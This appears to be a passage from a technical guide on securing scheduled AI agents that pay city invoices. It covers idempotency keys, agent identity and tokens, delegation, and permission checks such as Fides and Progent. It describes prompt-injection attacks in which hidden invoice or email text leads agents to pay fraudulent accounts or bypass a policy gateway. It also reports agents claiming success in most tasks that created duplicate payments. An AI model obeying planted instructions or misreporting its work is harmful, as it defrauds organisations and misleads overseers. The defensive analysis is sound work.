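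The natural solution is to check the bank's list of drafts before trying again. Li (2026) tested how well this works in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by simulating six services, including billing and email, making requests fail in controlled ways, and counting what had happened. When only the reply was lost, six frontier models created a duplicate in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked first. When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing, and sent it again, creating duplicates in 56% of cases. These percentages cover only requests that were deliberately made to fail. Real duplicates would be much rarer, since most requests don't time out.

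Li gives a short proof that better models won't solve this. A request that seems to be missing may be lost or only delayed. Until a delayed request arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that would eventually resend a lost request may therefore also resend a delayed one, so the request arrives twice.

Waiting before checking reliably prevents duplicates only if the longest possible delay is known and short. When every delayed request took 90 seconds to arrive, waiting two minutes before checking avoided duplicates in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, duplicates still occurred in 16% of cases after an hour's wait. Models made fewer duplicates with services that offered no way to check. In those cases they usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer.

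Payment companies solve the problem with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request with a given label and answers any repeat with the result of the first. If the agent labels its request "supplier 318, invoice 2291", it can resend the request until the bank replies and still create only one draft. When Li let every service accept keys, the overall share of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 repeats of delayed requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

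Whether a model reuses the right key can depend on trivial wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 10 of 40 cases when the extra one was described as a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was called an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

Recognising a retry by its identifier assumes that the sender will repeat exactly the same request, as a script does. After a timeout, an agent may instead replan. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that it may change the details, split the request or switch to another tool, so that the second attempt no longer carries the identifier of the first.

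Suppose the agent describes a payment as "Invoice 2291" in its first request and as "Pipe repair, town hall, inv. 2291" in its second. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the time period. Under that formula, the new wording produces a new key, so the bank creates a second draft. If the agent keeps the old key but changes the wording, a bank that follows the same rules as the payment company Stripe will reject the request. The rejection prevents a second draft unless the agent responds by making up a new key.

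It is better to compute the key only from facts that identify the debt. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) gives each tool a list of the fields that make up the key, and by default the tool answers a repeat within 24 hours with the first result. If the fields are the supplier number and the invoice number, the description no longer affects the key. But 24 hours is too short for the city, because a draft left in doubt on Friday could be duplicated on Monday. A key can also be too broad. If the city pays the road salt supplier for 52 tonnes now and for the other eight after Thursday's delivery, it needs two payments on one invoice, so the key should include the delivery note.

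Ordinary software should choose the key. Li suggests a harness that fixes one key for each intended action and replaces any other key the model supplies on a retry.

A key does not prevent a second payment if the agent switches to a different service, for instance by emailing the bank to request the payment. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving the amount in a shared record before sending anything, and keeping the reservation for as long as the outcome is unknown. The city's policy check could then refuse any second payment for invoice 2291 until the bank confirms what happened to the first. This works only for payment requests that go through the policy check, and some plumbers will wait an extra day while a clerk calls the bank.

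Software beneath the agent can undo these precautions, because many connectors automatically resend failed requests without informing the model. In Li's tests, adding automatic resending cut the share of tasks in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report gave little warning of the problem.

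### Limits on time, steps and money

A run with no live user needs a limit because nobody is there to notice if it keeps repeating steps without making progress. By default, OpenClaw stops a cron job in a fresh session after 60 minutes and an ordinary heartbeat after at most ten. Hermes instead ends a run after ten minutes without activity. This lets a long job finish, but an agent that repeats the same useless tool call is never idle, so it also needs a limit on steps or total time.

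A run's step limit should be based on the size of the job. If each invoice takes about four tool calls, a normal morning of 40 invoices needs 160 calls, and a limit of 100 would stop the run at around the 25th invoice every day. Friday's catch-up run, with 160 invoices, might exceed even a generous limit. This is harmless if the next run picks up the invoices that don't yet have a draft.

Retries across runs need a limit. In Anderson's system, an agent checked for work every 15 minutes, so without a limit it would have retried the same unfixable bug 96 times a day. Hive stops trying after three failed attempts, notifies the operator and keeps the bug on its list.

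Usage limits can stop a scheduled task even when nothing is wrong with the task. Claude Code's scheduled tasks draw on the same subscription allowance as their owner's own work. If the owner uses up the allowance on Thursday night, Claude Code may reject Friday's run, unless the organisation has turned on paid credits, in which case the run goes ahead and adds to the bill. GitHub events are also subject to hourly caps. Claude Code drops events over the cap instead of saving them for later, so a task that must handle every event also needs a scheduled run to look for the ones it missed.

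## Whose name the agent acts in

When the invoice agent opens the accounts mailbox at 06:00, the mail server checks which account is making the request. The agent can use a staff member's account, so that everything it does appears as that person's work, or it can have its own identity and act on that person's behalf. The choice affects whose permissions limit the agent and whether the morning run continues after that person leaves.

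### Borrowed accounts

The quickest arrangement to set up is for the agent to borrow a person's access. Suppose Ana Ruiz, an accounts officer, connects her own email and bank access for the agent to use. Suppliers would get emails in her name, and the bank would list her as the creator of 40 drafts made while she was asleep. Claude Code's scheduled tasks work in much the same way.

In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues call this kind of sharing impersonation. They compare it to a nightclub that admits each member by a secret code. If a member gives her code to a friend, the club can't tell which of them came in, and she can shut the friend out only by changing her own code. An agent that signs in with Ruiz's password creates the same two problems. If it uses a separate token for her account,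 the city can cancel the token without locking her out, but the log may still show only her name.

A borrowed account also weakens the separation between preparing a payment and releasing it. If Ruiz's account can release payments, the agent can too. Suppose the bank requires one person to create a draft and another to release it. Ruiz checks the agent's drafts and tries to release them, but the bank refuses because she appears to have created them. The office will probably ask a colleague to release them instead. The bank's log then shows two people behind every payment, although only Ruiz checked it.

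People shared passwords with colleagues before they had AI agents, and they now lend their accounts to agents too. In an August blog post, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described users oversharing their credentials with agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). NIST said many of the problems in the post have troubled identity management for decades.

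### An identity of its own

Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, gives every agent its own account and offers two modes. Workday's *Agent Security* explains that in delegate mode, a user asks the agent to do something, such as request a day off, and the agent does it on the user's behalf. In ambient mode, a schedule or event starts the agent, which acts as itself. Delegate mode isn't meant for scheduled work, so the invoice agent would run in ambient mode.

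In delegate mode, the agent can do only what both its own skills and the user's permissions allow. Workday gives the example of a recruiting agent that can create job requisitions, a skill that an administrator makes available to chosen groups of staff. Workday first checks that the user belongs to one of these groups, and then checks the user's own permissions. Using the agent therefore gives a recruiter no additional access, and someone outside the chosen groups can't create a requisition through it, even if they have permission to create one by hand.

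In ambient mode, Workday checks only the agent's permissions, so if an administrator gives an ambient agent too much access, no user's permissions limit the mistake. A related danger is the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own permissions for somebody who lacks them. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, a program that translates code into a runnable file has permission to write to a billing log. A user who can only read the log names it as the output file, and the program overwrites the billing records. The invoice agent is in a similar position, because a supplier can't create a draft payment but can send text to an agent that can.

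The two modes also leave different records. In delegate mode, Workday logs the agent under "By User" and the person under "On Behalf Of User". In ambient mode, the agent appears under "By User" and there is no person it acted for. An auditor can therefore tell what Ruiz requested from what the agent did on a schedule. But for the invoice agent, the log doesn't show who set up the task or who answers for it, so the city has to record that elsewhere.

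An agent that works in both modes needs two accounts, each with its own credentials. According to Workday's *Setup Considerations*, this prevents confusion in authorization and auditing. With one account, an administrator who gave the agent more access for a nightly report would also give it more access during the day.

### Tokens and token exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without having the person's password. To set it up, the agent's software sends Ruiz to a login server in her browser, where she signs in and approves a specific kind of access, such as creating draft payments. The login server sends the software a code. The software proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to each request it makes to the bank.

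Many access tokens are short texts that list who may do what and until when. The login server signs the text, so the bank can detect any change. Other tokens are random strings, and the bank has to ask the login server what each one allows.

The harness should hold these tokens and keep them away from the model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) strictly requires this, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model reveal any credential it can read. Keeping the tokens from the model prevents this theft but not misuse. A hidden instruction in an invoice could still make the agent call its payment tool, and the harness would attach the token as usual.

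An ordinary OAuth token can show Ruiz as the user and leave the agent's part unclear. Token exchange can make both explicit. The agent sends the login server one token that represents Ruiz and another that represents itself. The server checks that the agent may act for her, then issues a new token for a particular service. Workday uses an exchange of this kind in delegate mode. A token for the invoice agent to use at the bank might contain:

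```json
{
  "iss": "city-login-server",
  "aud": "bank-payment-service",
  "sub": "staff-2047",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "drafts:create",
  "exp": 1796625000
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement by the server that issued the token. The "iss" and "aud" claims identify the issuer and the service the token is for. The subject, "sub", is the person whose authority the agent uses, here Ruiz under her staff number. The actor claim, "act", identifies the agent as the requester. "Scope" limits the token to creating drafts, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 06:30 UTC on Monday 7 December 2026. Without the actor claim, the bank would see only staff member 2047 and could not tell from the token that an agent was acting for her.

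### What the bank can conclude

If the signature is valid, the bank knows that the city's login server issued the token for this bank, and that the server accepted the agent as acting for staff member 2047. The bank can refuse to release a payment because the scope covers only drafts, and it can log the identities of both the agent and the staff member.

All this depends on the bank trusting the city's login server. Kasselman and colleagues describe an extra step for cases where the bank accepts only tokens from its own server. The agent gets a signed statement from the city's server and exchanges it for a token at the bank's server.

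The bank can't conclude that Ruiz wanted this payment. She may never have seen invoice 2291, and the token would be identical if the agent were following a fraudster's hidden instruction. Biometric Update reported that Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity checks, raised the same problem at an authentication conference this autumn. He was describing agents whose login is valid but whose specific intent nobody has verified. The token also omits the condition that a draft must match its purchase order, so the bank can't enforce that condition.

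The access token also doesn't prove that the agent sent it, because by default anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. The login server can prevent this by tying the token to a secret key that the agent's software must also prove it has. Inside the bank, one request may pass through several programs. The first can swap the access token for a transaction token that fixes details such as the amount, so a thief who found the new token in a log file couldn't use it to turn a payment of €4,180 into one of €41,800.

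The name "invoice-agent" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the software in general or to the copy running this morning. If Monday's run overlaps with Tuesday's, both may send the same name, and the bank can't tell them apart without a run number. Two working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed this distinction in November, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). Flanagan adds that knowing which software made a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether a service should allow it.

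Bucci and colleagues are similarly sceptical about how useful an agent's identity is. If somebody drives into the back of your car, you want to know who was driving, not the vehicle's identification number. The agent's identifier helps the bank to block it, but a malicious operator can start another agent under a new identifier. In that case, the bank needs the identity of whoever gave the agent its task, or of the company that provided the model.

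However, identifying the person reduces their privacy. Flanagan worries that services could use shared identifiers to link what a person's agents do in different places and so learn what that person is trying to achieve. This matters more for someone using an agent to look for a new job than for a city paying plumbers. Even so, the bank doesn't need Ruiz's name, because a staff number that only the city can match to a person is enough.

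### When the user is absent

OAuth's approval step needs a person at a browser, and nobody is there when the task runs at 06:00. The access token from Friday's run has expired by Monday. The agent therefore needs authority that lasts from the day Ruiz sets up the task until its final run. The ways of providing that authority have very different results if she moves to the parks department in September and leaves the city in December.

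The simplest method is to store a refresh token. When Ruiz approves access, the login server also gives the agent's software a long-lived token that can only be used to get new access tokens. Every morning the harness sends the refresh token to the server and receives an access token for that day, still in Ruiz's name.

Her move to parks has unpredictable effects. If the order system applies her current permissions, the agent may lose access to purchase orders overnight. If the system checks only what she approved in the spring, the agent keeps matching invoices in her name even though she no longer works in accounts. When she leaves the city's employment, IT staff disable her account. The login server should then refuse the refresh token, and the next run fails even though nothing is wrong with the agent. A service that manages its own tokens might not be notified that she has left, so the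 agent could continue to act as her there. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services subscribe to notices of events such as a disabled account and stop accepting the affected tokens.

A service identity avoids this dependence on Ruiz. The agent signs in as itself, as Workday's ambient agents do, so her transfer and departure do not affect the run. This is good for suppliers, but the agent can keep running after everybody who understood it has left. Its token has no human subject, so the city can find out who is in charge of it only from a separate register.

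Kasselman and colleagues advise against using fixed keys to prove an agent's identity. These keys tend to last a long time, are hard to replace, and work for anyone who copies them. If Ruiz kept a copy of the key when she set up the agent, she could still sign in as the agent after leaving.

Fixed keys also tend to be shared. The person who creates an agent often has no authority to create accounts at the services it will use, so an organisation can end up with one credential for all its agents and no way for the services to distinguish one agent's actions from another's. Carleton (2026) proposes in *Workload Authorization Grant* that the platform hosting the agents sign a statement for each one, which the agent exchanges for access tokens. Each agent has an identifier that the platform never reuses, and a service has to establish trust in the platform only once. Carleton works at Anthropic,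 and the proposal is a first draft.

The third option is a broker, a service that issues a short-lived credential for each run. At 06:00 the harness proves to the broker which program it is and where it is running, using evidence from the cloud platform or from secure hardware. The broker checks that the city's grant is still in force and issues a credential that lasts half an hour. Companies already use similar methods for ordinary software. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes how programs on cloud platforms obtain credentials without managing long-lived secrets themselves.

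The long-lived authority still exists, but the broker now holds it. A thief would gain more from breaking into the broker than from stealing one agent's key, and if the broker is down at 06:00, no agent runs. In return, the city gets a check on the grant 250 times a year instead of once. If somebody has connected the broker to the staff records, it can look up Ruiz each morning and find that she has moved to parks. Without that connection, it is no better than a service identity at detecting her move.

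Somebody must also decide what happens when the check fails. Stopping the agent on Ruiz's first day in parks would delay 40 suppliers a day. The broker could keep issuing credentials for ten working days while warning the accounts manager, then stop unless the manager names a new owner. The best arrangement for the invoice agent is probably its own service identity, a broker that issues its credentials, and a named owner whom the broker checks. A stored refresh token is more reasonable for a personal task, such as summarising Ruiz's calendar, because that task should end when she leaves.

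### Chains of agents

An agent can pass part of its work to another agent. Suppose the invoice agent receives a 30-page invoice for a bridge repair and has a document-reading agent extract the totals. The second agent needs access only to that file. If the invoice agent shared its own token, the second agent could also create payments, and the bank would attribute them to the invoice agent.

The rule that no one can delegate more authority than they hold prevents this. In the account of Bucci and colleagues, each person or program in the chain can delegate some or all of their permissions and later withdraw what they passed on without affecting other delegations. Ruiz may read the mailbox, look up orders, and create and release payments. She gives the invoice agent all of these permissions except releasing payments, and the agent gives the reader access to one file. The city can trace responsibility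 for a mistake by the reader back along the same chain, through the invoice agent to Ruiz and the city.

A token can show the chain of delegation by placing one actor claim inside another. In the document reader's request, the outer claim names "document-reader" and the one inside it names "invoice-agent". Under the IETF's 2020 standard for token exchange, the receiving system may base its decision only on the subject, the current actor and the token's other top-level claims, and earlier actors are included only for information. The nested names are therefore a useful history, but they don't limit authority at each step. The login server has to do that by refusing to issue a token with more authority than the one it received.

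Narrowing the reader's authority limits what it can do itself, but its output can still influence other agents. If the bridge invoice contains a hidden instruction to make a payment, the reader cannot create the payment, but it can repeat the instruction in its summary. The invoice agent, which can create payments, then reads that summary, so it should treat the reader's output as untrusted content, just like the invoice.

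Some organisations might prefer to forbid agents to pass on authority. Bucci and colleagues argue that such bans backfire, because an agent or person who needs help will share a credential or relay the other party's requests, and the log then shows the wrong actor. Their argument is reasonable for people in a hurry, but an organisation that controls the harness can prevent some of this by giving its agents no tool for starting other agents. The invoice agent could read the 30 pages itself, but this would expose the agent that creates payments to more of a stranger's text.

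### Where the standards stand

Most of the technical parts already exist. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and others, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related sign-in standard, with credentials and descriptive data for agents. A person could then delegate limited authority to an agent, and a service could trace the agent's requests back to that person. The paper also proposes a way to translate permissions in everyday language into access rules that people can audit.

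In February 2026, NIST sought comments on a proposed project in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to link it to the person who authorises an action. They proposed to demonstrate existing standards, including OAuth, in NIST's laboratories and to publish a practice guide. The project would begin with agents inside organisations, leaving out external agents from untrusted sources.

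About 650 responses arrived by email, most with dozens of pages attached. Biometric Update reports that NIST then published a summary and decided to consider consumer uses as well. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, said that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh, and that more of them favoured adapting. In October the agency published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on the subject. The demonstration was still being planned, according to the programme for a November conference talk, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

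The IETF's main effort grew out of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI. They treat an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program, and explain how to combine existing standards to identify and authorise it. One of them summed up the case for this approach in IDPro's *Assembly Required*: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap."

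The IETF's workload identity working group (WIMSE) discussed the draft in June. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), Yaron Sheffer supported taking it on but thought it read like a "shopping list of standards" and wanted a clearer account of how the group's own work fits with OAuth. The July version puts the user in the subject claim and the agent in an older OAuth field, "client_id", which holds only one name and so can't show a chain. Kasselman had written in the June meeting's chat that the actor claim "may help fill a gap", according to the IETF's log.

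By 9 September the working group had adopted the text by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, not that the IETF has approved it. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months and can change at any time, so a city that writes the draft into a contract should specify the version.

The July text doesn't cover how to turn a task such as "match each day's invoices" into a list of permissions, which it leaves to a planning step before the agent asks for access. It also says that the existing protocol for sending a request to a person's phone doesn't fit well when an agent needs that person's consent halfway through a run, as a scheduled agent might, and that more design work may be necessary.

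## How permissions limit what a run can do

An agent can end up able to do something nobody authorised even when the login server issues its token correctly and the service checks it correctly. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent is allowed to send one particular summary to Alice. Its policy, the written rules that express the grant, names both the summary and the recipient, but the system turns this policy into a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. If the agent writes to Bob, the mail service finds a valid credential and delivers the message.

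The invoice agent's token has the same gap, since its scope covers any draft payment. The city has to enforce the grant's other limits elsewhere.

### Two conditions for staying within a grant

Zhou and Zhang's condition for the agent's plan is:

A(π) ⊆ G

π is a plan, the steps the agent intends to take. A(π) is the set of permissions those steps require, and G is the set the current grant provides. The sign ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Zhou and Zhang consider only plans that do the job well enough, since an agent that did nothing would need no permissions. A plan to look up an order and create a draft meets the condition, but a plan to email the supplier for a corrected invoice doesn't, because the city never gave the agent permission to send email.

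Their condition for the controls is:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules the organisation uses to implement it. E(M(P)) is every effect those controls would allow. These effects are expressed in technical terms, such as "transfer to the account ending 0417", and α translates them into the policy's terms, such as "pay supplier 318". ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows.

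In the mail case, a message to Bob is on the left side of the condition but not on the right, so the condition fails even if the agent only ever writes to Alice. A year of runs without a violation is therefore weak evidence that the limits are right. The city also has to work out what its controls would allow if the agent behaved as badly as possible. A program can check this only if the policy is in a simple formal language, the tool descriptions include every effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls.

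The translation can also go out of date. Suppose the agent reads scanned invoices with a text-recognition tool, and an update makes the tool send each scan to an outside company. The tool's name and inputs stay the same, but each use now discloses a supplier's bank details. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that list what each tool can read, send and change. Somebody would have to review a tool's contract whenever the tool changes.

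### Four places to set a limit

The easiest limit to set is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never pay an account that isn't on the supplier list", but it works only if the model follows it. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. Some models refused every attack and one refused only 38%. The most expensive model refused half, so spending more on a model doesn't solve the problem. Better wording helps somewhat. In the simulated banking tasks of *The Same Zero* (2026), a strengthened prompt cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.3% to 1.9% without reducing the number of completed tasks. In a harder test, one attack in 16 still succeeded.

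**A policy check on each tool call.** Many software kits for building agents don't include one. They let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but by default they don't authorise each call, according to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common kits. An agent with a tool for creating drafts can then create any draft. For the invoice agent, a rule might look like this:

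```
always allow: read today's invoices, look up an order, look up a delivery note

when the agent calls create_draft(supplier, delivery_note, account, amount):
    order = the order that delivery_note belongs to
    owed  = quantity on delivery_note × price in order

    allow the call if
        order was placed with supplier
        and account is the one on the city's list for supplier
        and amount is no more than owed
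        and delivery_note has no draft yet
    otherwise
        block the call and put the invoice on the clerk's list

block every other call
```

The account, price and quantity all come from the city's own records, so nothing printed on an invoice can change them. The rule is also stricter than a check against the purchase order. If road salt costs €80 a tonne, a draft for €4,800 would match the order for 60 tonnes. But the supplier delivered only 52 tonnes, so the rule limits the draft to €4,160, even if the model overlooks the delivery note.

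*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that limits should cover the data a tool returns. The order lookup, for example, could leave out the prices the city pays other suppliers.

The check should run on a machine that the agent can't change. Kodathala built a gateway of this kind and tested it on simulated banking tasks, where it blocked all seven calls that attackers had induced. It also blocked one legitimate first-time payment. The city would have the same problem with every new supplier, whose first invoice would wait until somebody added the firm to the list.

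Kodathala's gateway also ties each call to a recent signed message from a user, but a scheduled run at 06:00 has no such message. The scheduler could sign as a system user, but this would add little protection, because any calls prompted by a hidden instruction in an invoice would be made under the same identity as the rest of the run. Only limits on the calls themselves would stop them.

**A limit in the affected system.** Besides refusing to let the agent release payments, the city's bank could reject payments to accounts that aren't on the city's approved list, or cap the daily total. These limits hold even if an attacker controls the agent, its harness and the city's policy check. But the bank has no purchase orders or delivery notes, so it can't detect that a genuine supplier has billed for eight tonnes too many.

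**Confinement of the network and files.** The computer that runs the agent can block every connection except those to the mail server, the order system and the payment gateway, and can open only one working folder to the agent. This makes the other controls harder to avoid. When Kodathala let two agent programs keep their built-in tools for commands, files and the web, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never went through the gateway. Confinement is the least precise of these limits, since a firewall that permits connections to the payment gateway can't distinguish a good draft from a bad one.

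In general, limits that are harder to get round can use less information about the task, so the city needs all four limits. If the model obeys a line of white text and tries to pay a fraudster's account, the instruction has failed, but the policy check blocks the draft. If the agent tries to contact the bank without going through the check, the network blocks the connection. If the network block also fails, the bank refuses to pay the unknown account.

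### Rules that change during a task

Someone at the city can write the invoice rule by hand because the job is the same every morning. An agent that takes varied requests needs different rules each time. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules and an ordinary program controls how they change.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The model first writes a rule that allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading emails and posting to Slack. Before any new rules take effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether they would allow a call that the old rules blocked. These would, so the system asks for approval. When the agent later finds the user's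 Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This change only removes permissions, so it takes effect immediately.

One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The instruction may fool the agent and even the model that writes the rules. But sending email would require expanding the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse.

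Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents performed their tasks about as well as before, and only 6% of the rule changes in AgentDojo needed approval.

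In a scheduled run there may be nobody to approve even those 6%. The system can refuse all expansions, refer them to a person or accept them all. The city would have to refuse them, because automatic acceptance would let the hidden instruction through. Any invoice that needed wider permissions would then go to the clerk.

The rules must also describe the task correctly. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed up For*, enforced similar rules while a model was generating its tool calls. When the rules were correct, no attack succeeded, including attacks the researchers had tuned to beat the defence. This is easier to achieve for recurring tasks, since a person can check one set of rules carefully and use it 250 times a year.

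### Tracking where a value came from

A rule that checks the contents of a call doesn't check where they came from. When a new plumbing firm sends its first invoice, the city's list has no account for it, and the only account number available may be the one on the invoice. The number looks the same whether it came from a fraudster's email or from a form that a clerk has verified by telephone.

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and keeps it attached as programs copy or combine the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Fides that works this way. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. Another lists who may read the data. Before a tool call takes effect, ordinary software checks the labels against a rule, such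 as "create a payment only if the decision to pay and the payee's account both come from trusted data". Under this rule, an account number from an untrusted email cannot be used for the payment, however convincing the email is.

Applied simply, this would stop the invoice agent almost immediately. Nobody can tell which words in a model's input influenced its output, so once the model has read one invoice, everything it writes counts as untrusted. Fides therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planning model sees only a name, such as "invoice_1", which it can pass to other tools. To learn something from the hidden text, it sends the text and a question to a separate model that has no tools. That model can also be restricted to answering yes or no, or choosing from a fixed list, which leaves very little room for it to pass on a hidden instruction.

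With Fides, the invoice agent could work as follows:

1. It fetches an invoice, which the software stores as "invoice_1" and labels untrusted.
2. It asks the separate model which of the city's open orders the invoice belongs to, with the list of open orders as the only possible answers.
3. It looks up the chosen order and its delivery note in the city's own records, which are trusted.
4. It creates a draft with the account and amount from those records.

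At worst, a fraudulent invoice could make the separate model choose the wrong open order, and the draft would still go to a supplier the city owes money. But the choice of question matters because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a one-word answer to "is this draft approved for external release?" can be enough to leak a confidential document. The city shouldn't let the contents of an email determine whether a supplier's new bank details are approved, even if the only possible answers are yes and no.

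Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, against attackers who knew which tools the agent had. The table shows how many attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and how many tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| Type of task | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ordinary agent with label checks | Tasks completed, Fides with label checks |
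|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 33 | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 11 | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 48 | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 60 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the label checks on, none of the attacks succeeded, compared with 152 without them. The benchmark's automatic scorer counted three successes against Fides, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and found no real breach. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against Fides, so hiding the text isn't enough.

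With these checks, average completion across the four types of task fell from 84% to 50%. Some of the drop came from GPT-4o mixing up the names of hidden texts, and a stronger model, o1, raised Fides's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. But many banking tasks failed because they told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule forbids. The invoice agent avoids this problem only because the city has its own record of what it owes. If an agent simply paid bills as written, these checks would block most of its work.

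Other systems also complete fewer tasks under stricter controls. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that makes its whole plan before it reads any data. That design alone stopped all but four of 949 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Adding information-flow control stopped the other four but cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%.

The best result of 2026, from *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. The paper argues that earlier systems leave an agent stuck after a refusal. Its own system returns a list of permitted ways to continue, such as completing a missing step or getting approval for that one call. The agent can also start a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted text. The copy can return only a few fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the software then discards the copy.

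Kravchenko and colleagues ran this system with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On their benchmark of 20 office workflows, it completed 88% to 90% of tasks and no attack succeeded. Without the protections, agents completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks, and 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. On a second benchmark, built from a public list of threats to agents, the system completed 64% to 77% of tasks, again with no successful attacks. Without the suggested ways to continue, completion on the office workflows fell to 35% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

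No attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected trials. If the trials were independent, this would put the true rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence, but they weren't, because the researchers repeated 44 task designs many times. Kravchenko also gives an address at a company, Archestra, and the researchers wrote the office workflows themselves. Their system easily beat two set-ups of Fides on those workflows, but their Fides rules left out several of the limits that the workflows tested, so the comparison is little evidence about Fides.

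They left out AgentDojo because leading models now resist its attacks without any defence. The 152 successes against GPT-4o therefore overstate how easily simple attacks work today. But better attacks still succeed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models followed some planted instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

### Limits that several agents share

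Checking each call separately can miss a limit on the whole task. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items.

The rule against delegating more authority than one holds, which *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) also adopts, doesn't help here, because neither buyer has more authority than the agent that delegated to it. The problem is the buyers' combined authority, and neither buyer's credential contains information about the other.

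The city could have the same problem if it starts two copies of the invoice agent to clear the backlog after a long weekend. Suppose the road maintenance budget has €50,000 left and each copy has a valid invoice for €30,000. Copy A looks up the balance and finds €50,000. Copy B does the same before A creates its draft. Both then create their drafts, and the city has committed €60,000.

The solution is to make the check and the deduction one indivisible step, called an atomic reservation. More careful checking wouldn't help, since both copies checked correctly. Copy A requests that the budget database set aside €30,000 if at least that much is left. The database completes this step before it handles anything else, so when it processes copy B's request, only €20,000 is left and the request fails. B then puts its invoice on the clerk's list. The city keeps A's reservation until the bank confirms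 what happened to the draft, just as it would after a timeout.

A shared record of this kind can also show when a single agent breaks a limit in several steps. If the city requires a manager's approval for payments above €5,000, an agent could create two drafts of €4,500 for one debt of €9,000, and each would pass the check on its own. The policy check therefore has to add up everything the agent has already drafted for that order.

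### When limits get in the way

One objection to tight permissions is that they stop useful work, and the Fides results support it. OpenAI also warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools.

However, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that researchers have been making the wrong comparison, because operators normally make an agent without these defences ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%, one with simple label checks finished 35.5%, and one with Fides finished 50.1%. This measure is more relevant for a run at 06:00, and it shows that the stricter software gets more work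 done.

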